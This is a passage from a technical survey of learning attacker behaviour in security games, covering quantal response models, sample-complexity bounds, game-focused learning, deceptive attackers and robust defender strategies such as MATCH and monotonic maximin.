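These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 91%, because strong correlations are much rarer with more models. Ford and colleagues left a model out of a comparison if the test set was its own training data or its own strategy's data, which left six models in most comparisons and three in the rest. If errors and earnings were unrelated and normally distributed, about 6% of correlations among six models would fall below −0.70, and about 25% among three, or roughly 11% overall. So accuracy was a poor guide to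 earnings in the network games, though probably better than no guide.

Each model was fitted to about 33 choices per graph, compared with 330 in the earlier experiment, but Ford and colleagues concluded that the quantity of data wasn't the problem. They plotted the error against the number of choices for three of the graphs and found that for most models it had levelled off by 33. This suggests that more choices of the same kind would have added little, though choices of a different kind might still have helped.

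### More variety in the data

Ford and colleagues measure variety by counting the distinct combinations of reward and coverage that an attacker can choose from, which they call the exposed attack surface. For example, three routes might lead to one destination and a fourth to another. If two of the first three are equally well guarded, those two count once, so the total is 3.

Each of their 15 graphs has three destinations with different rewards, so its count is at least 3 and the total is at least 45. The total for choices made against maximin was 50. In 11 of the graphs, maximin guarded all routes to a given destination equally, which left people with only three distinct options.

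Three options give two independent ratios between attack shares. Both are needed to estimate SUQR's two weights, for coverage and reward, leaving none to test whether people combine coverage and reward as the model assumes.

The second training set came from people who had faced one of the SUQR-based strategies, which vary the coverage more. Its total was 86, and only three graphs were at the minimum. Both sets came from about 47 people. Ford and colleagues found that predictive reliability was about twice as high for the models trained on the more varied set.

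This result is less solid than it sounds because it rests on only two training sets, which may have differed in other ways that mattered. Also, four models were trained on the first set and only three on the second. If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation below −0.70 would still turn up about 15% of the time with four models and 25% with three, so some of the doubling could come from having fewer models.

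Ford and colleagues also looked for features of the networks that made accuracy a worse guide. Single features such as size and average route length explained little. Accuracy tended to be a poor guide in networks with both few roads out of the starting points and at most six junctions in between (a correlation of 0.72). They found this combination after trying many others on just 15 networks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

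### How much data is enough, and of what kind?

Theory gives a better reason to believe in variety. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015) tried to explain the puzzle that Ford and colleagues had found. They used a standard machine-learning framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Each data point pairs a coverage with the target that someone attacked under it, and the pairs are drawn at random from a fixed source. They asked how many pairs a learner needs so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its average prediction error on new pairs from the same source is within $\alpha$ of the best that its type of model can achieve.

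For a version of SUQR in which each of the $T$ targets has its own fixed attractiveness, the answer is of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + T\log\frac{T}{\alpha}\right).$$

Halving $\alpha$ requires a little over four times as much data, and doubling the number of targets, $T$, requires slightly more than twice as much. Ordinary SUQR, which uses the same few weights for every target, needs even less data because $T$ appears only inside the logarithm.

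Sinha and colleagues also analysed a far more flexible model, which assumes only that attack probabilities change smoothly with coverage. For this model, the second term becomes $T^{T+1}/\alpha^T$. With eight targets and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is more than $10^{16}$.

These are upper limits, and they can be far too pessimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested the models on records of 655 poaching attacks in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, which they divided into 2,423 squares of one square kilometre. With so many targets, the flexible model should have done very badly, but it predicted the number of attacks best, with an error of 2.15 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.9 for ordinary SUQR. SUQR did better on cleaner data from online players, with 16 coverages and about 40 attacks on each. Nobody tested a patrol strategy based on the predictions in either case.

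Their result about strategies needs stronger conditions than the result about accuracy. Let $\epsilon^*$ measure how far the best model of the chosen type is from the truth, and let $\Delta = (\alpha + \epsilon^*)^{1/3}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, planning against the learned model costs the defender at most

$$C\epsilon + 2\sqrt{2}\,\Delta$$

compared with the best coverage, where $C$ depends on how sharply responses change with coverage. This holds if responses do change smoothly, and if the data contain enough coverages within a small distance $\epsilon$ of two particular ones. Those are $x^*$, the best coverage, and $\hat{x}$, the coverage that the defender ends up choosing, the same two that appeared in the breakdown of regret.

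Nobody knows $x^*$ in advance, so in practice the data have to include a wide range of coverages. Sinha and colleagues warn that otherwise a model can score very well by being right only about the coverages in the data, as logit response could at even coverage in the three-target game. They recommend collecting attacks under many coverages rather than collecting many attacks under a few.

The guarantee is also rather loose. Even if some model of the chosen type is exactly right, so that $\epsilon^* = 0$, halving $\Delta$ requires an $\alpha$ eight times smaller and therefore at least 64 times as much data. If no model of that type is exactly right, more data does not reduce $\epsilon^*$. An attacker who always best-responds also violates the smoothness condition.

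A designer who is confident about the form of the model can manage with much less variety. Under SUQR, the logarithm of the odds between two targets is

$$\ln\frac{q_i}{q_j} = w_1(x_i - x_j) + c_i - c_j,$$

where $c_i$ collects everything about target $i$ except its coverage. One coverage can't separate $w_1$ from the constants, but a second one can, because the constants cancel when the two equations are subtracted. In the three-target game with the published SUQR weights, even coverage gives log odds of 3.49 for target 2 over target 1. With coverages of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the log odds are −2.42. The difference in coverage between these targets has gone from 0 to 0.6, so $w_1$ is (−2.42 − 3.49)/0.6, or −9.85, which is the weight that produced the data.

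De Nittis and Trovò describe a method that works for a broader family of models and finds a nearly optimal strategy from attackers' responses to only three coverages. It requires every target to receive at least a minimum share of attacks under each coverage, and it assumes that attackers don't change their behaviour over time. Three coverages are enough because the model's assumed form determines the predicted responses to all the untried ones.

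### Equal errors, unequal losses

So far, the problem has been data from the wrong coverages. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) shows that predictive accuracy can be misleading even without that problem, using examples small enough to follow in full.

The defender has one guard for three targets, which the attacker values at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1, whichever target is hit. If the guard catches the attacker, the attacker gains nothing and the defender loses nothing. The attacker always chooses the target with the highest expected value. The defender's best strategy is to guard the targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which makes the expected value of each target 0.2 to the attacker. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the attack is on one of the first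 two targets and the defender's expected loss is 0.5.

Suppose the defender estimates the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0. This estimate is badly wrong because it treats the third target as worthless, but it leads to exactly the same coverage. An estimate of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 is much closer to the truth, with a mean squared error 100 times smaller. Yet it moves 6% of the guard's time to the third target and raises the loss to 0.53.

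The main argument uses two targets and compares errors of equal size. The attacker's values are $z_0$ and $z_1$, which add up to 1, with $z_0$ the larger. To make the targets equally attractive, the defender covers each with a probability equal to its value. If she overestimates one value by $\epsilon$ and underestimates the other by the same amount, the attacker attacks the underestimated target because it has too little coverage.

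Suppose that the true values are 0.8 and 0.2, and that $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The estimates 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean squared error as 0.7 and 0.3, but very different consequences:

| Estimated values | Target attacked | Loss if both targets cost the defender 1 | Loss if the game is zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (correct) | either (tied) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | the first | 0.30 | 0.24 |
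| 0.9 and 0.1 | the second | 0.90 | 0.18 |

When a successful attack on either target would hurt the defender equally, her expected loss is a third as large if she underestimates the more valuable target's worth to the attacker than if she overestimates it. If she underestimates it, the attacker goes to that target, which still has 70% coverage, whereas if she overestimates it, he goes to the other target, which has 10% coverage. In general, the larger loss is $(z_0 + \epsilon)/(z_1 + \epsilon)$ times the smaller one, so the direction of the error matters most when the attacker values the targets very differently.

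In the zero-sum version, it is instead better to underestimate the minor target, because a successful attack there does less damage. A designer therefore can't fix the problem with a general rule such as "when in doubt, guess low for valuable targets". Perrault and colleagues extend the zero-sum result to logit attackers and show that, as $\lambda$ grows, the possible loss approaches that for an attacker who best-responds perfectly.

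### Training a model on the defender's value

If accuracy is the wrong score, one remedy is to train the model to increase the defender's expected utility, which Perrault and colleagues call game-focused learning. A neural network predicts how attractive each target is from its features, such as animal counts and distance to the park's edge in a wildlife park. A solver finds the best coverage against those predictions. The program then estimates the defender's utility from that coverage and adjusts the network to raise the estimate. The usual two-stage method first trains the network to predict attacks and only then computes a coverage.

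The program has to calculate how a small change in the predictions would change the best coverage. This is difficult because the defender's value can have several peaks, as in other quantal response problems. Perrault and colleagues fit a simple quadratic function around the peak that the solver finds and use it to estimate how that peak would move.

The other, more fundamental difficulty is that estimating what a new coverage would earn requires predicting how attackers would respond to it, and the data contain only their responses to old ones. Perrault and colleagues assume a SUQR attacker with a known weight on coverage. They take the logarithm of each target's observed share of attacks and subtract the effect of the old coverage, which leaves the target's own attractiveness. They can then add the effect of any new coverage.

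In simulations with 100 features per target and few recorded attacks, the game-focused method usually earned more than the two-stage method, even when the two-stage method was tuned for small amounts of data. The advantage faded as the number of attacks per training game increased. With eight targets, it was statistically significant up to 10 attacks per game but not from 12 onwards. This makes sense because a nearly perfect model has few errors to redistribute.

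They also used people's choices from 88 of the games run by Nguyen and colleagues. With 24 targets, the game-focused method earned up to 66% more than the two-stage method, and most of the differences were significant. With eight targets, the gain was at most 33% and usually not significant, and with only five training games, the two-stage method did better.

The game-focused method's predictions were worse throughout. Even where it earned much more than the two-stage method, its cross entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, was 2 to 20% higher. Its advantage in earnings was largest where the two-stage model was most accurate, the opposite of what Perrault and colleagues expected to see if the method succeeded by handling uncertainty better. They found that it made smaller errors on targets that contributed a lot to the defender's result and larger errors on the rest, while the two-stage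 method's errors were about the same size for both.

Perrault and colleagues calculated the earnings in this test against simulated SUQR attackers, not new human players. They estimated how attractive each target was from the old choices and set the weight on coverage to −8.23, the same value they gave the learning program. The experiment is good evidence that training on value helps when the response model has the right form, but it doesn't show what happens when the form is wrong and the network is therefore trained to maximise the wrong score.

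### Robots that practise on simulated people

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues studied the same question in robotics rather than security games in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026). Engineers often train robots by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that would be slow and dangerous with real people, so the robots practise on simulated ones. Simulated people are usually judged by how closely their movements resemble recordings of humans. The study tested whether the models that score best on this measure also train the best robots.

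They used two tasks. In one, a self-driving car has to travel fast and safely among other cars on a motorway. In the other, a robot hand has to reach a human hand that is passing it an object. They built eight models of human drivers. Three followed rules from traffic research, three were neural networks trained on recordings from German motorways, and two accelerated and steered at random. They also built six models of the person handing over the object. They trained a separate robot policy (a rule for choosing actions) against each model, then tested every policy against a second version of every model, fitted to different recordings.

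For each realism score, they picked the model it ranked highest and checked how well the policy trained on that model did, averaged over all the test models. Their regret runs from 0, if the score picked the best model to train on, to 1, if it picked the worst:

| Realism score | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in hand-picked features, such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
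| Fréchet distance (compares the averages and spread of learned features) | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density (how tightly simulated movements cluster around real ones, in learned features) | mostly 0.44 or more | 0.00 to 0.02 |

Choosing by the same score could give the best model for one task and the worst for the other. The ranges come from changing the settings of the network that extracts the features. In driving, one of these changes raised the regret of the Fréchet distance from 0.01 to 0.85. Several scores worked well in particular cases, but an engineer would have had to train the robots first to find out which ones.

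The scores also didn't reflect some glaring faults. A simple neural network was the most human-like driver by the average difference in hand-picked features, but it crashed in 63% of its simulated trips. The three rule-based drivers almost never crashed.

Training a policy against the same model that controlled the other cars in the test didn't always give the best results. When the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, one of the three rule-based models, the policy trained against that model earned an average reward of 26.9. The policies trained against the other two rule-based models and the three neural networks all earned more.

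No strategy can beat the best response to the true opponent, but this result is still possible because 40,000 steps of trial and error don't produce a best response to any opponent. The simulated drivers also determine which situations the car meets while it is learning, and well-behaved traffic may offer few chances to learn how to avoid a crash. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the crash-prone neural networks trained better policies because they were harder to deal with. Difficulty alone wasn't enough, since the random drivers crashed even more often and produced poor policies. The behaviour may have to be challenging but still regular enough to learn from. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this hypothesis separately. The pattern was also less clear in the handover task, where both sides are trying to cooperate.

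The scoring method may also explain the weak link between realism and performance. The final score gave equal weight to every test model, including the drivers who steered at random. A policy could therefore earn a high average by coping with drivers unlike any on a real motorway, while the realism scores measured closeness to real drivers. Testing the policies with human drivers, or at least weighting the test models by how closely they resemble human drivers, might show a stronger link.

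## What happens when the opponent adapts or misleads the model?

Real opponents react while designers study them, but the methods described so far treat their response as fixed. A poacher soon learns whether a snare caught an animal or a ranger found it, and may choose a different spot next time. Poachers also face new coverage when rangers refit their model and move their patrols. A model that correctly describes last season's choices can therefore mispredict next season's.

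### Five rounds against the same poachers

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had the same people play a security game repeatedly over several weeks. Players from Mechanical Turk acted as poachers in a park of 25 squares with nine rangers. They saw a map of the coverage of each square and chose one square for a snare. The defender lost more from a successful snare in a square with more animals, while the poacher's reward depended on both the animals and the distance to the square.

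Each model had its own group of players, and about 38 people per group finished all five rounds. Every group faced maximin in round 1, because there were no data yet. After each round, Kar and colleagues refitted each model to its group's choices so far and used the new best coverage in the next round.

Fitting SUQR to the choices from round 1 gave a positive weight on coverage (2.9 in one park layout and 1.4 in another), as if guards attracted poachers. The best strategy against such a model provably never randomises, so it would leave some squares permanently unguarded. Maximin probably contributed to this result. It puts more guards where there are more animals, so it is hard to tell from the choices made against it whether poachers were drawn to the animals or the guards.

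Their remedy was to replace coverage $x$ with a perceived coverage

$$f(x) = \frac{\delta x^\gamma}{\delta x^\gamma + (1-x)^\gamma},$$

and fit $\delta$ and $\gamma$ along with the weights. The weight on coverage then became negative. The fitted curves were S-shaped, with people playing down low and medium coverage and exaggerating high coverage, much as Abbasi and colleagues found in their metro game.

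Even with this correction, the model-based strategies did badly at first. Kar and colleagues tested plain SUQR, a Bayesian version that estimates separate weights for each attack, and a robust version that plans for the worst set of weights seen so far. In round 2, all three earned significantly less than maximin. In the layout with most animals near the park's edges, the plain SUQR strategy scored −5.26 and maximin −0.18.

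Plain SUQR improved as the data included more varied coverages. In the layout with most animals in the centre, it beat maximin from round 3 onwards, but it took all five rounds to make up its early loss. The robust version beat maximin there in rounds 4 and 5 but was still behind in total. The Bayesian version did worst throughout in both layouts, although PAWS, a program for planning real anti-poaching patrols, originally used it.

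In a real park a round can last for months, so a bad second round could mean a loss of animals that later success can't reverse. The defender may also have to repeat the early rounds of learning if the game changes. Kar and colleagues give the example of a Ugandan park where the construction of an oil refinery and the return of rhinos changed the game.

### How SHARP uses success and failure

The players responded to their own results. On average, 75% of those who had succeeded chose a similar square in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. "Similar" means close in coverage, number of animals, penalty and distance. Some of this difference may not come from learning, because players who failed had more often chosen well-guarded squares and may have differed from the others to begin with.

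Kar and colleagues built this pattern into a new model, SHARP. For each combination of features that players faced in a round, it calculates

$$V = \frac{\text{successes} - \text{failures}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. The average of $V$ over the rounds so far is the combination's attractiveness, $A$. If players haven't faced a combination, SHARP estimates $V$ from the five most similar ones they have faced, giving closer ones more weight. The square's score is then

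$$(1 - dA)\left[w_1 f(x) + w_4 D\right] + (1 + dA)\left[w_2 \phi + w_3 P_a\right],$$

where $D$ is distance, $\phi$ is the number of animals and $P_a$ is the poacher's penalty. As in SUQR, a higher score means a higher probability of attack. The fitted weights make the first bracket negative and the second positive, so past success shrinks the deterrents and enlarges the attractions.

The number $d$ sets how much weight SHARP gives this record. With five rounds, it is 1/4 after the first round, then 1/3, 1/2 and 1. In an example with $d = 1/4$, a square where every earlier attack succeeded gains about 1.1 points, which roughly triples its odds of attack relative to a square whose score stays the same. Kar and colleagues justify raising $d$ over time because attackers have faced a wider variety of situations, but the formula uses only round counts, so $d$ would rise just as fast if the defender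 used the same coverage every time.

SHARP beat all its rivals in every round after the first, including two further layouts with randomly scattered animals. In round 2 of the edge layout, it scored −0.10, only slightly better than maximin's −0.18, so early on it mainly avoided the heavy losses of the other models. A version with $d = 1$ from the start did better than plain SUQR but worse than SHARP, which suggests that both the adjustment for past results and the initial caution helped.

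The adjustment may also help for a reason that has little to do with psychology. Poachers succeed most often in thinly guarded squares, and SHARP predicts more attacks where they have succeeded, so it tends to send guards back to those squares. A strategy that Kar and colleagues computed without the attractiveness term assigned no guards to several squares that contained animals.

### An attacker who pretends to make mistakes

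The poachers in this experiment had no reason to mislead anyone. But an attacker who knows the defender is collecting data can choose badly on purpose, taking a small loss now to face a weaker defence later.

Suppose one perfectly rational attacker makes all the attacks in a two-round version of the three-target game. In round 1, the defender splits the guard's time evenly and fits $\lambda$ to the attacker's choices. In round 2, she uses the best coverage for the fitted $\lambda$, and he attacks whichever target is best for him.

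| Attacker's behaviour in round 1 | His average value, round 1 | Coverage in round 2 | His value, round 2 | Defender's value, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the best target | 5.33 | 0.15, 0.64, 0.21 | 1.05 | 3.51 |
| Imitates λ = 0.76 | 5.23 | 0.23, 0.48, 0.29 | 3.28 | 0.64 |
| Imitates λ = 0 (random choice) | 1.11 | 0, 1, 0 | 4.00 | −10.00 |

The first row gives the values that the defender approaches as the fitted $\lambda$ grows without limit. To imitate $\lambda = 0.76$, the attacker needs to send only about one attack in 60 to the worse targets. He loses 0.10 per attack in round 1 by doing this, but gains an extra 2.23 per attack in round 2, because a defender who expects mistakes compensates by making target 2 more tempting.

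Imitating random choice harms the defender far more, because the defender then always guards target 2 and leaves target 3 open. Compared with honest play, the attacker loses 4.22 per attack in round 1 and gains 2.95 per attack in round 2, so he benefits overall only if round 2 has at least 1.4 times as many attacks as round 1.

The data usually come from more than one attacker. Nguyen, Sinha and He (2020), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, study a rational deceiver among ordinary attackers who follow logit response. The defender can't tell which attacks are the deceiver's and fits one logit parameter, $\lambda$, to all of them. In their experiments, the deceiver gained significantly and the defender lost.

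Because maximum likelihood matches the model's average attacker value to the average in the data, the deceiver can lower the fitted $\lambda$ by attacking poor targets and raise it by attacking good ones. Let $\bar U(\lambda)$ be the average value to logit attackers under the coverage in use. If he adds $f$ attacks for every honest one, and his own targets have average value $u$, then

$$\bar U(\lambda_{\text{fitted}}) = \frac{\bar U(\lambda_{\text{true}}) + f u}{1 + f}.$$

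Suppose the honest attackers in the three-target game have $\lambda = 0.76$, and the deceiver adds one attack for every ten of theirs. At even coverage, he can move the fitted value anywhere between about 0.44 and 0.78. He can make the attackers look careless much more easily than he can make them look careful, because they already choose the best target 98% of the time.

### Planning for a range of true attackers

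Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, work backwards from the fitted $\lambda$ that the defender sees to the true values that could have led a deceiver to produce it. They prove that these values form an interval whose ends both rise with the fitted $\lambda$.

This makes the interval easy to search for. The defender guesses a true $\lambda$, computes the deceiver's best manipulation, and checks whether it would give a fitted value above or below the one she fitted from the data. She then adjusts her guess and repeats. When there are few attacks, chance also affects the data, so Butler and colleagues run the search with ten different sets of random numbers and take an interval that covers all the results.

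The defender then chooses the coverage with the best worst-case value across the interval. She also allows for the deceiver, who stops pretending in the second phase and attacks the target that is best for him. His share of the attacks determines how much weight she gives to that target.

Butler and colleagues tested the method in simulated games with 20 and 30 targets, using data from five coverages with 50 honest attacks each. A wary defender, who used the method, earned significantly more than a naive defender, who ignored the deception, and the deceiver earned significantly less. As the deceiver's share of the attacks grew, the naive defender's value fell steeply and the wary defender's fell much more gradually. The deceiver's value also fell, because the wary defender increasingly planned for a perfectly rational attacker.

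These gains depend on the defender knowing both sides' payoffs and the proportion of attacks that are deceptive. She also assumes that the deceiver expects a naive defender. An attacker who anticipated the counter-measure might manipulate the data differently, but the experiments don't include such an attacker. They also don't include one who spreads the manipulation over many steps, a problem that *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) studies.

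Attackers can also lie about what they want. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019) proved that an attacker who can feign any payoffs does best, whatever his true aims, by seeming to want whatever hurts the defender most. The defender then plays maximin. In the three-target game, maximin covers target 2 only 20% of the time, so the attacker's true payoff there is 7.18 instead of 1.05. The defender gets her guaranteed −4.38 instead of the 3.51 she could have had. The proof relies on the structure of security games and doesn't extend to Stackelberg games in general.

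### Exploiting an opponent who counts past moves

The same problem arises outside security games whenever a player predicts an opponent's future actions from the frequencies of their past ones. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner whose behaviour depends only on how often the other player has used each action. The main example is a learner who always picks the action that would have earned the most against those past actions.

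Ahmadi and colleagues define the deception bonus as the difference in payoff between a deceiver's best sequence of moves and the best mixed strategy the deceiver could announce and stick to. One of their games changes the earlier coin-matching game by letting the learner, who wins if the coins match, pass for a tiny payment. The deceiver's best announced strategy is still to flip a fair coin, which earns nothing.

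Suppose the deceiver instead alternates, starting with tails. Whenever tails is one ahead in the count, the learner shows tails and the deceiver switches to heads. When the counts are level, the learner passes. The deceiver wins about half the rounds and loses none, because the learner treats a strict pattern as a series of random draws.

The bonus can be arbitrarily large in some games and is zero in others, such as when one action is best for the learner whatever the deceiver does. In random games, Ahmadi and colleagues found a much larger average bonus when the game was zero-sum. In the other games, some outcome often suited both players, which may leave less to gain from deception.

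They also proved that finding even a roughly optimal deception against this learner is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This hardness gives the learner little protection in small games, where their algorithm finds the exact optimal deception. The results assume that the deceiver knows the learner's rule, or at least a family of rules that contains it.

### Does a model of a fixed opponent converge to the truth?

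Some methods can stay wrong indefinitely even if the opponent never adapts or deceives. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) examines Bayesian Best Response, a method researchers have used in poker. Before play, it draws a small number of candidate strategies from a prior distribution. It then weights them by how well they explain the opponent's moves and best-responds to the weighted average.

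If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time but no candidate plays it more than half the time, no average of the candidates can be right. A subtler failure occurs when the truth is an average of the candidates. Suppose the opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the candidates are:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
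| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

An equal mixture of A, B and C would match the opponent exactly. But each time the opponent has played all three moves once, the method multiplies each candidate's weight by the product in the last column. After 300 rounds with equal numbers of each move, A has over 600 times the weight of C, B has almost none, and A's share keeps growing with more data. The method then plays scissors, with a predicted gain of 0.2 points per round, but the actual average is zero.

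Ganzfried proposes searching all possible opponent strategies for the one with the highest posterior probability. This problem is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. He proves that the estimate converges to the opponent's actual strategy if that strategy is fixed and the player keeps using, often enough, a set of strategies whose combined results reveal it. Best-responding to the current model doesn't guarantee that the player will use such a set. For example, a poker player who never bets with a weak card may never learn how often the opponent would fold.

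The practical gain in Ganzfried's experiment was small. He played 3,000 hands against each of 100 fixed opponents in Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards. The new method ended up earning an average of 0.573 per hand and Bayesian Best Response 0.557, while a player who knew the opponent's strategy would have earned 0.576. The error might reduce earnings more in a larger game, because ten candidates would represent its possible strategies much less well.

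### Choosing actions in order to learn

If best-responding doesn't reveal enough about the follower, a leader can choose some actions in order to learn more. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher information to measure how much an action would reveal. Fisher information is high when small changes in the unknown parameters would noticeably change the follower's predicted behaviour.

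For SUQR's weight on coverage, $w_1$, the Fisher information from one attack is the variance of coverage, $x_t$, under the model's predicted attack probabilities. In the three-target game, this is zero when coverage is even and about 0.019 when coverage is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If the defender already knew the other weights, 100 attacks under the uneven coverage would let them estimate $w_1 = -9.85$ with a standard error of about 0.7.

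In Chen and colleagues' method, the leader re-estimates the follower's parameters by maximum likelihood after each round and picks the most informative next action. Another version picks the action that minimises the leader's predicted cost minus $\rho_t$ times the information, where $\rho_t$ shrinks towards zero as the leader learns. With quadratic costs, Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's action approaches the one she would choose if she knew the follower's parameters.

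The proofs assume a follower who uses quantal response with a known $\lambda$, a cost function of known form, and parameters that never change. They also assume that *every* action available to the leader would distinguish the true parameters from false ones. Uniform coverage cannot distinguish the true $w_1$ from false values, so the theory would need changes before it applied to that case. The theory also does not allow for a follower who recognises an experiment and gives a misleading response.

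### When practice teaches the opponent

Testing a strategy directly requires no model of the opponent, but each test shows the opponent what the strategy does. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, consider a player who tries strategies in practice games and then either picks one for the next game or declines to pick. The player wants a strategy whose chance of winning that game is still above a target.

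Suppose a player stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An opponent who knows this rule and sees the same results can let the strategy win until the player stops, then fix the weakness just before the game that matters. Lyu and Xu prove that no rule whose stopping time depends only on the observed results can both avoid bad choices and reliably find good ones.

Their solution is to keep the stopping time secret by having the player draw a secret random threshold between 0 and 1. A score rises as evidence accumulates that the strategy beats the target, and the player picks the strategy when the score reaches the threshold. In any one game the score rises by at most $\varepsilon$, the chance of a bad choice that the player is willing to accept, so the opponent can't find a moment when the player is likely to stop.

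This protection requires much more practice. If the strategy starts with a winning chance $m$ above the target $p$, the number of games needed is of order

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\varepsilon m^2}.$$

If the opponent may adapt, the number of games the test needs grows with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted error. If the test has to work only against a fixed opponent, the number grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing the accepted error from 5% to 1% therefore takes five times as many games when the opponent may adapt, compared with about one and a half times as many when the opponent is fixed. The player needs the extra games even if the opponent turns out not to adapt, and the strategy's advantage has to last throughout the practice. The guarantee against bad choices also assumes that once the opponent has pushed the strategy below the target, it stays below for as long as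 the player keeps using it.

Lyu and Xu tested a version for several strategies on rock-paper-scissors, starting from positions in 21 recorded matches between people and an adaptive bot. Their program took over from the human player after round 100 and looked for a strategy at least 55% likely to beat the bot in the next round. In 8.8% of replays with 80 more rounds available, it picked a strategy that still met this target, compared with 4.8% for a standard likelihood-ratio test.

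With 200 rounds available, its success rate fell to 1.6%, and the other methods never picked a strategy. The larger budget lengthened the first screening test from 2 rounds to 32, which gave the bot more time to learn the strategy being tested.

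## Which strategies give guarantees when the right model is unknown?

Airports and wildlife parks rarely have time for hundreds of practice rounds, and some have no attack data at all. Their planners can instead look for a strategy that does reasonably well against a whole set of possible attackers. If $Q(x)$ is the set of responses that the defender considers possible under coverage $x$, she solves

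$$\max_x \min_{q \in Q(x)} V(x; q).$$

A strategy optimised for the worst case over a set of possible responses guarantees at least its predicted value, as long as the true response is in the set. If the set contains every response, the solution is the maximin strategy. If it contains only one fitted model, there is no protection against errors in that model. Each further assumption about the attacker shrinks the set and raises the guaranteed value, but excludes more of the people who might attack.

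### Limiting what each mistake can cost

MATCH, the strategy that beat quantal response in the experiments of 2012, comes close to assuming nothing. Pita and colleagues let the attacker choose any target, but they tie the defender's loss from an unexpected choice to the attacker's own loss. If $b$ is the attacker's best target, the defender solves

$$\max_x \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad \gamma \le U_d(b), \qquad \gamma - U_d(t) \le \beta\,[U_a(b) - U_a(t)]$$

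for every target $t$ that doesn't have a permanent guard. The experiments used $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0$ the defender gets the same worst-case guarantee as maximin, and with a very large $\beta$ she gets the SSE.

If no target has a permanent guard, averaging the second condition over the attackers' choices gives a guarantee against any response at all:

$$V(x; q) \ge \gamma - \beta \times (\text{the attackers' average loss from their mistakes}).$$

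The guarantee gets weaker as attackers get more careless. In the three-target game with $\beta = 1$, the coverage is about 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34, and $\gamma$ is −0.79. The defender earns −1.01 against logit attackers with $\lambda = 0.76$ and −1.62 against SUQR attackers. The SUQR result is very close to the best attainable, −1.57, although the calculation uses no data on how people choose.

Against an attacker who best-responds perfectly, this cautious strategy gives the defender much less than the 3.51 they could have had. It also does badly against attackers who make large mistakes. If they all went to target 3, losing 5.14 points each, the defender would get −5.93, well below maximin's −4.38.

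The choice of $\beta$ is also somewhat arbitrary, and Pita and colleagues left a method for estimating it to later work. The condition compares the defender's points with the attacker's, so doubling all the attacker's payoffs changes the defender's strategy even though it doesn't change which target is best for the attacker.

### Better targets attract at least as many attacks

Monotonic maximin, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2013, assumes that attackers never choose a worse target more often than a better one:

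$$U_a(i) \ge U_a(j) \;\Rightarrow\; q_i \ge q_j.$$

Two targets of equal value must therefore attract equal shares of the attacks. The defender maximises her value against the worst response that meets this condition. She needs the attacker's payoffs, but not $\lambda$ or any other behavioural parameter.

The condition comes from the economists Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, who proposed four properties that any reasonable quantal response function should have. Every option has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, raising an option's payoff makes it more likely to be chosen, and a better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one. Functions with all four form the regular family mentioned earlier.

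Every regular function satisfies the condition of Jiang and colleagues. If target $i$ is strictly better than target $j$, it is more likely to be chosen, by the fourth property. If the two are equally good, their probabilities must be equal, because making $i$ slightly better would put its probability above $j$'s, making it slightly worse would put it below, and probabilities change continuously. The condition therefore covers logit response with any $\lambda$, probit response, and any mixture of groups with different values of $\lambda$. It also covers some responses that aren't regular, such as a perfect best-responder who splits ties evenly.

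Finding the worst response in the class is easy once the coverage is fixed. Jiang and colleagues show that it is enough to check attackers who choose uniformly among their $K$ best targets, for each possible $K$. In the three-target game, monotonic maximin gives:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.3732 | 0.5277 | 0.0991 |
| Attacker's value $U_a(t)$ | −1.85 | 2.61 | 2.61 |
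| Defender's value $U_d(t)$ | −3.66 | 1.50 | −8.81 |

Targets 2 and 3 tie for best, so they must get equal shares, and their average value to the defender is −3.66. Target 1 is also worth −3.66 to her, so it makes no difference how many attackers go there instead. The defender earns −3.66 against every logit attacker, from random choice to near-perfect rationality. (Jiang and colleagues print a worst case in which attacks split evenly between targets 1 and 3, but their own numbers imply an even split between 2 and 3.)

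The guarantee holds only for attackers in the assumed class. SUQR attackers fall outside it because they don't rank targets by expected value. Under this coverage, 73% of them attack the lightly guarded target 3, and the defender earns −6.15. A best-responder who breaks the tie against her always attacks target 3 and leaves her with −8.81, which is worse than she gets from the SSE coverage against any attacker.

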